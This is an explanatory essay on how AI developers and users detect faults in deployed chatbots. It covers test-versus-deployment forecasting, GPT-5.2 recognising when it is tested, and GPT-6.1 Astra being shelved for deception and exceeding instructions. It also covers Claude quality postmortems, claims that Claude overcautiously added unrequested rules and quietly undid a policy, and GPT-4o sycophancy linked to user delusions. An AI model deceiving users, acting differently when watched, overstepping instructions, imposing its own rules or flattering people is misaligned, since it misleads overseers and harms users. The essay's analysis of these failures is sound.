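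The researchers compared a standard test from OpenAI's system cards, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, with a method they call deployment simulation. In the simulation, they cut off real conversations with the previous model after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. After the new model's release, they graded real conversations in the same way.

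When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the standard test correctly predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Deployment simulation was right 92% of the time. This comparison is slightly harsh on the standard test, because developers choose difficult prompts to find weaknesses, not to forecast how often ordinary users will run into them. But readers of a system card could easily take a better score to mean that users will see fewer failures.

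Deployment simulation also had failures. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Its worst error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Although the simulation used real users' prompts, its software differed from the real product, and the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to those differences. If the software had matched, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

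With calculator hacking at 35.2 cases per 100,000, a developer who ran 1,000 perfectly representative tests would have a 70% chance of seeing none.

The study is also less informative about long sessions than its size suggests. The conversations could contain many earlier messages, but the new model wrote only one answer in each. In a real session, its first answer would affect the user's next message, and a fault might build up over an hour. Williams and colleagues simulated several exchanges in preliminary experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates were averages over ordinary traffic, which could easily hide a problem that occurs only in the longest sessions.

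### When the model can tell

A model, unlike a soil sample, may behave differently when scientists are watching. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as questions phrased like an exam.

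A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks. In tests for scheming and similar misconduct, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If noticing a test makes a model behave better, the developer's results will be too favourable, and running more tests of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in them. Simulated conversations largely avoid this problem because they begin with what real people wrote.

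### Failures that developers find before release

Developers still have reason to test models before complaints arrive. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

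Members of the public could not have reported these faults, because none of them had access to the model. Even with access, some might never have reported the deception, since people who have been successfully deceived don't know it.

A failure in a test is also easier to interpret than a clean result. A developer needs only one clear, reproducible case to conclude that a model can deceive people, but has to show that the tests resemble real use to conclude that the model is safe there. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 750, one harmful answer among 520 prompts should change people's minds more than 520 clean results would.

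The difficult prompts that made such poor forecasts can help tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is then as good a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts, if those prompts produce the harm once in a thousand times with an unsafe model and half as often with a safe one. But an attack that succeeds almost equally often against both is nearly useless for this purpose, however high its success rate.

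### Where the comparison with Cumbria is weak

A developer can respond to a mistake much faster than the ministry could, because nobody could change the peat. A developer can rerun its tests overnight and change a model's instructions or restore an older version within days. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The drawback of this speed is that each change makes the last assessment a little out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the hidden instructions and in what people used the model for may each explain some of that variation.

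Developers also have records of how people use their models, whereas the ministry had no readings from the fells before 1986. A developer that hears of a new fault can search old conversations for it. But the records have gaps. OpenAI's main study left out its business customers, its programming tool Codex, people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and everyone who reached a model through other companies' software. It also left out conversations with attached files. The study therefore doesn't cover, for example, someone who pastes a 200-page contract into a chatbot through their employer's account.

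Outsiders have much less data. To see how well an independent researcher might do, Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of cases. That is better than chance, but it would not settle an argument between a company and its customers.

The ministry wasn't neutral, since it had to protect both farmers' incomes and shoppers' confidence, but it didn't sell the lamb, whereas a developer earns money from the model it is assessing. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, and that companies keep much of what they learn about their models' safety to themselves. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a developer will sometimes delay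 a release despite this risk. However, OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged that the model had missed it, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell if the standard had been lower.

Epic also assessed its own product, and it was three years before Michigan published a different result. Michigan could do so because it had the records of its own patients. Someone who suspects a chatbot has got worse usually has only their own conversations to go on, and can't tell from those how many other people have the same problem.

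## What happened when users said Claude had got worse?

Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Both times the users were right, although the company's tests did not detect the problem at first. Anthropic then published a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, which gave more mundane causes than many users had suspected.

The software developer Simon Willison has said that complaints like these often prove unfounded. Answers vary by chance, and users may come to expect more of the model or give it bigger projects. A company with millions of users will therefore hear that its model has got worse even when the model hasn't changed.

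### August and September 2025

Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent. Engineers eventually found three faults, all in the systems that run the models.

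On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers meant for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Ordinary requests got worse answers there. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread work between servers accidentally increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

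The error affected far more people than one would expect from the 0.8% figure. About 30% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. The error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's, so most customers there could honestly say that Claude was working fine.

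On 25 August engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, and Claude occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code an obvious syntax error. The problem affected the larger models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault was in how the software chose each word. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks at random among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic's software on the TPU chips used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the flaw. In late August engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the problem that had made it necessary. After that, the same prompt could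 work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether an engineer had switched on the debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have reached some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of traffic this fault or the stray tokens affected.

### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also said that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a real drop in quality, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 fresh questions through the live system, the model normally gets 80% right, and 0.8% of the questions, or eight, go to the wrong server. If the wrong server turns half of those from right to wrong, the score drops by 0.4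 percentage points, while chance alone will often move it by more than one. At the peak of 16%, the score would drop by 8 points, which would be hard to miss, but Anthropic was not yet running its quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

Engineers also had trouble examining the bad answers, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit how and when staff can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The controls protect users, but they left engineers with very little to work with when someone complained on social media without submitting the conversation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the server change, staff didn't connect the two at first.

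Anthropic said that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Users who blamed server load were close to the truth in one respect, because a change to load balancing unintentionally made the routing error much worse.

### March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints was mostly about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), Anthropic traced them to three changes in its products. The changes did not affect developers who connected to the models directly.

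| Change | In force | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Anyone who didn't raise the setting again |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Anyone who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Users of Claude Code generally |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Some users had complained that Claude took so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its evaluations had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the loss worth accepting. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

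The loss of earlier reasoning was a bug. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation so that it has a record of why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn from then on and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made people run through their usage allowances faster than they expected.

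The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions, and to 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from Claude's hidden instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop.

These changes affected different users at different times. Programmers who had set the effort to high by hand avoided the first, and those who never left a session idle avoided the bug, so two colleagues could use the same model on the same day and disagree about whether it had got worse. Someone affected by all three would have seen problems start in early March, get worse in late March, clear up by 10 April and return on 16 April. Taken together, the reports looked like a general decline with no single cause.

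Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Many staff were using an internal version for testing new features, and an unrelated experiment on that version made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce. A change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An automated test will find such a bug only if it includes an hour's pause in the middle. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

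### The analysis of 6,852 session files

The best-known evidence from users appeared in early April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. According to VibecodeHQ, Laurenzo and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once. Vanik posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and said that Claude had produced it from his data.

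Claude Opus 4.6 analysed 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit. After 8 March it read 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read, up from 6%. The typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

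Many of the later reasoning blocks were hidden from users, so Claude estimated their length from the coded signature attached to each. This was a sensible method, because the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.97 in the 7,146 cases where both were available. The analysis then linked the decline in quality to the hidden reasoning, because complaints began on 8 March, the day the share of hidden blocks passed half.

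Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 6 April on GitHub and in *Issue*, a discussion among programmers on Hacker News. Cherny thanked the analysts and said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. An analysis of stored files might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Cherny also named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning: the lower default effort in early March, and "adaptive thinking", which since 9 February had let the model set how long it reasoned.

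Vanik's data support Cherny's claim about hiding the reasoning. Estimated reasoning was about 560 characters long in the first days of March, when nearly all of it was still visible, and about 600 after all of it was hidden. But hiding the reasoning can't explain the fall in February, when every block was visible, and neither can the lower effort setting, which came later. Adaptive thinking is the only one of Cherny's explanations left.

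About five hours later Cherny gave a different answer to a user who had sent in five conversations and whose requests had all used high effort. Posting as bcherny, he reported that Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, on turns where it did no reasoning, and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning. Cherny suggested switching it off while the company investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but the person who had sent the conversations soon reported more bad results. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it may leave out one cause of what these users saw.

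### How much of the analysis holds up?

Reads per edit did fall in Vanik's data, but the lower effort setting can't have caused most of the fall because it only took effect on 4 March. The weekly figure had already dropped from 21.8 at the end of January to 6.3 a week later and 3.2 in the last week of February. The lowest figure after 4 March was 1.6.

His way of working had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Judging by the percentages, the early period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the two weeks after 8 March. One Hacker News commenter asked whether dozens of agents adding code at that speed had made a mess that no model could maintain. Vanik's text acknowledges the expansion but attributes most of the extra cost to Claude.

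Another of its measures is weaker than it looks. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude trying to stop early or avoid blame for a fault, and it went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he seems to have written it because of the trouble, in which case the lack of earlier alarms is unsurprising. The analysis also counts Claude's admissions of poor work, which came after a user had corrected it. Other users tried cruder measures. One found more than four times as many expletives per word in his recent messages, and concluded that either the model had got worse or he had become less patient.

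The most serious accusation was that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to how busy its servers were. The report's author, posting on Hacker News as noxa, said that Claude had been reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, but the figure in the analysis is a little over a quarter. Claude had also compared times of day and found that, after 8 March, reasoning was about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than in working hours. Rationing would produce the opposite pattern if the servers were busiest in working hours. The report still treats the variation between hours as a sign of rationing, although the figure for 1 a.m., when reasoning was longest, is based on only 13 blocks. Evenings may be a busy time for the servers, but the comparison doesn't really test the theory if either result would count as support.

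So the analysis was good evidence that Claude was reasoning less and checking less in these projects. It was much weaker evidence about why, and it didn't show that Anthropic was rationing anything.

### Right about the decline, unsure of the cause

There was some reason to suspect that Anthropic was short of computing power. Nolan reports that Claude had suffered outages, and that Anthropic had tightened limits at busy hours and announced fewer large data centre deals than some rivals. OpenAI's head of revenue told staff in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, though OpenAI is a competitor and so not a neutral source. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand, and the April postmortem says that the company never does so intentionally.

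The faults that Anthropic found explain much of what users described, so there is less need to suppose a secret plan. But outsiders can't inspect the servers, so they have to take the denial largely on trust. The word "intentionally" doesn't apply to the idle-session bug, which was an accident, but Anthropic did choose the lower effort setting knowing that it would make Claude somewhat less intelligent. Cherny said that users had asked for lower token use and that a pop-up had told them about the change. Many users felt that the company had not made the change clear enough.

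Several programmers on Hacker News had noticed no decline, and most of them broke their work into small, carefully specified steps. On 6 April, another pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. The lower effort setting and the idle-session bug were both in force then, so an outside evaluation could miss them too. One commenter, however, reported the same decline when using Claude through Copilot, another company's product, which Anthropic's three changes can't explain.

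Advice to change the settings didn't satisfy users who had already changed them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote in a post Nolan quoted that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even at maximum effort. Users also asked Cherny why somebody had closed the GitHub report when he now seemed to be admitting a fault. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic had attributed part of the problem to users misunderstanding its settings, which is a mild form of the deficit model, and that explanation was wrong for some of them.

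Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, welcomed the postmortem but pointed out to LeadDev that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

### Would the first promises have caught the second problem?

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better tell a working system from a broken one, continuous evaluations on the live system, and better tools for investigating users' reports without giving up privacy. These may have helped. In 2026 the company said it could confirm immediately that the systems running the models were sound, which it could not do the summer before. But this time the faults were in Claude Code, the product built around the model.

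More sensitive evaluations would not have prevented the lower effort setting, because Anthropic already knew about the loss and accepted it. Continuous evaluations would have caught the idle-session bug only if they had used the public version of Claude Code and included a long pause. The promised evaluations would most likely have caught the brevity instruction, which lasted only four days, since a broader set of evaluations did detect the drop within days. At best, then, keeping the 2025 promises would have caught one of the three faults.

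The promise about users' reports was probably the most useful. Cherny could identify the turns that had no reasoning because a user had sent in conversations he could read. Anthropic wrote in April that the people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

Anthropic's new promises closely matched the new faults. It said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It would run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, and would release any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic found that its newer model, Opus 4.7, could spot the idle-session bug when given the faulty code and enough of the surrounding files, while Opus 4.6 could not. It therefore planned to give its automatic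 reviewer more of those files. Gradual release should help with faults nobody has thought of yet. Having more staff use the public version would have helped less with the idle-session bug than one might expect, because the display change hid the bug there too.

### Deliberate limits in June

In June 2026, less than seven weeks after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and deliberately weakened its help with some research on large language models, without telling the users affected. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the system card as saying that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anyone who read the card could learn of the practice, but a researcher who got a poor answer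 couldn't tell whether the safeguards had caused it or the model had simply made a mistake.

Researchers were furious. Anthropic apologised on 10 June, two days after the launch, and made the restrictions visible, according to *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The next day, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the reversal.

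The covert limits gave users a good reason to doubt the next denial, much as the 1957 fire had given Cumbrian farmers one. They don't show that the earlier denials were false, because they applied to one kind of work and had nothing to do with server load.

### The sabotage accusations of November

The next denial came in November. On the 24th Pietro Schirano, who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports a claim by a developer called Astropulse that an image model built with Claude's help was worse after 24,000 training steps than one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. A check of Astropulse's code found that Claude had ignored an explicit instruction and slowed the training by repeating calculations needlessly. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating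 company, said that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone.

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that nobody had trained Claude to sabotage work. Some of the reports looked to him like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He said this also happened with Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work, and advised users to have Claude review and remove such rules. He acknowledged that the June limits were a mistake. Anthropic had also held back some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, keeping them roughly at the level of Opus 5.5, but it had announced this at launch.

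Overcaution could explain why Claude made a rule that Kozloski didn't want, but not the rest of his account, in which Claude seemed to agree to a policy and then removed it without reporting it. If that account is accurate, he found a serious fault, whether or not anyone intended it.

Some users treated Claude's apologies as confessions. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything, because models tend to go along with an angry user's suggestion and may apologise even for a good decision. The same objection applies to the admissions of poor work in Vanik's analysis.

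Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, tested the accusation more directly. Du told Claude Code that its code would train a new model and that no human would review it. At first Claude seemed to take 42% longer and to produce 25% fewer programs that ran faster than a standard version. Another researcher then noticed that Du had overlooked a 20-minute time limit. In a larger test with 36 tasks, 虎嗅网 reports, the difference in quality shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant, and Claude wrote about a quarter more code when it expected no review. That counts against the idea that Claude deliberately does poor work whenever it thinks no one will review it. But 36 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect, and such short tasks are weak evidence about the long jobs in which Arbus says overcaution occurs.

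## What happened when users rewarded ChatGPT for flattery?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people or flattered them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. ChatGPT's users had helped to create this fault. As when programmers complained about Claude, the company's tests had looked fine, but this time the users' ratings had looked fine too.

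### Ratings as a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains a model after its initial training. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

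A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings have a weight of *w* in the total, the flattering answer wins when

*0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w, so w > 0.25*

Training favours the honest answer at a weight of 20% but the flattering one at 30%. A fairly small change in the weight can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though the main signal still rewards honesty.

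The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict ratings and then optimized ChatGPT too strongly for high predicted ratings. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he points out that people press thumbs-down in frustration, but that it is much less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up or why. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. For example, someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant is a poor judge of the reply.

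### Good scores and a bad feeling

OpenAI's tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI says the measures it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably do well on a test that counts approval, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to do.

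Some of OpenAI's own expert testers, however, said that the new model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the figures, and it launched the model because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. People complained loudly in public, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT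 each week, so the full release reached far more people who might recognise the flattery and object to it. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of written complaints from the effect of the other signals it was monitoring, but users identified the fault in their complaints, and it had not been clear from the ratings.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic to the company. He estimates that it had something like hundreds of measurements to check before release, and says that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.

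One episode can't establish that rule. The testers were right that something was wrong with this model, though they hadn't worked out what. But Lambert says that odd-feeling models are common, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often its testers have had similar doubts about a model that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all models, their unease before this launch was not much of a warning.

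This complicates the usual lesson of Cumbria. OpenAI's own testers were the people there most like the hill farmers. They knew the models from long practice, couldn't easily put what they noticed into figures, and were overruled by colleagues who had figures. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, a small group of users hid it by approving of the model, and other users exposed it by complaining. A manager told to "listen to users" would therefore have had reason both to launch the model on Thursday and to withdraw it on Sunday.

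### Do people prefer flattery?

Ratings would discourage flattery if people reliably noticed and disliked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do so in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

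The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
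|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". This is a serious problem for ratings because people can't mark an answer down for flattery they mistake for an impartial opinion.

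These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the results may partly show that people dislike criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and then choose which to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

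In a longer study by the same team, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of these versions over three weeks or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the researchers had deliberately chosen topics where flattery could do harm. Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, so waiting longer to ask for a rating might not have revealed a problem.

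Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found contrary evidence. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what the person was already inclined to do than against it. When the researchers made it even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less keen to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker.

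People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the ordinary chatbot than with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 experts for a prediction, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The researchers think that people who know a chatbot tends to agree with them can allow for this and still learn from the facts it gives.

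The studies are compatible if people like a moderate amount of agreement but get tired of more. The subject probably matters too, since people may want information when deciding how to invest but support after a row with their sister. Both ideas fit the April episode. Many people could have enjoyed the new GPT-4o for everyday questions while others found it absurd or alarming, and an average rating would not have shown the difference.

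### Who reports a fault that the user welcomes?

A programmer whose test files disappear knows something has gone wrong. But someone who has come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that the government is following them may think the chatbot is the first thing to have told them the truth.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team used software to classify the conversations without reading people's messages. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,000, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret.

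In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs of a newly adopted false belief had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average among people who had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, because they could see what had gone wrong. An A/B test would be almost useless for detecting the false beliefs. Even if every user with one had switched from approval to disapproval, a rate of 0.048% could lower the average approval rate by only about 0.05 percentage points, assuming they rated as often as everyone else. In practice, their ratings would raise it slightly.

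Some people do report their own delusions once they have recovered. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* presents accounts from ChatGPT users, including the woman in the headline. A belief that a soulmate will arrive can be tested, but a belief in secret surveillance may never be, since the believer can treat a lack of evidence as proof that the watchers are well hidden. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

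In other cases somebody else has to make the report. Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reported a lawsuit in July over an Alabama woman who had killed herself the previous year by walking onto a motorway. The suit alleges that ChatGPT stoked her religious delusions. Lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in a Japanese archive of company incidents. The suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims.

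These are allegations, and they have some of the weaknesses of the parents' reports about the MMR vaccine. A relative can see that someone became ill while using a chatbot, but some people become deluded without using one, and a person who is already ill may turn to a chatbot more often. Clinicians can help work out which came first, and Sharma and colleagues cite work by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and others that links long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs. One advantage over the vaccine case is that the conversation usually survives, so a court or a doctor can read what the chatbot wrote and when. This record can show whether the chatbot encouraged the delusion, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway.

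Reports like these also arrive late. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because healthy users recognised the flattery and complained, whereas the Alabama case reached a court the year after the woman's death. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore hear quickly about behaviour that irritates people, but slowly, if at all, about behaviour that isolates them. Relatives and doctors also can't rate the chatbot's responses, because they weren't in the conversation.

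### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back. OpenAI then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The protesters were defending GPT-4o in general, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, not the update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025.

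In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to sort the posts. About 22,900 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
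| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Help with work and daily life, and a shared history | 11% |

These figures show that the campaign was about more than affection, but not what most ChatGPT users wanted, because the hashtag attracted people who already supported the campaign and averaged nearly ten posts per account. An earlier study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found emotional attachment in about 27% and dependence for work or other practical tasks in about 13%. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and the change made much of that effort worthless. One person quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported an ordinary fault that OpenAI could test for,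 writing that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself".

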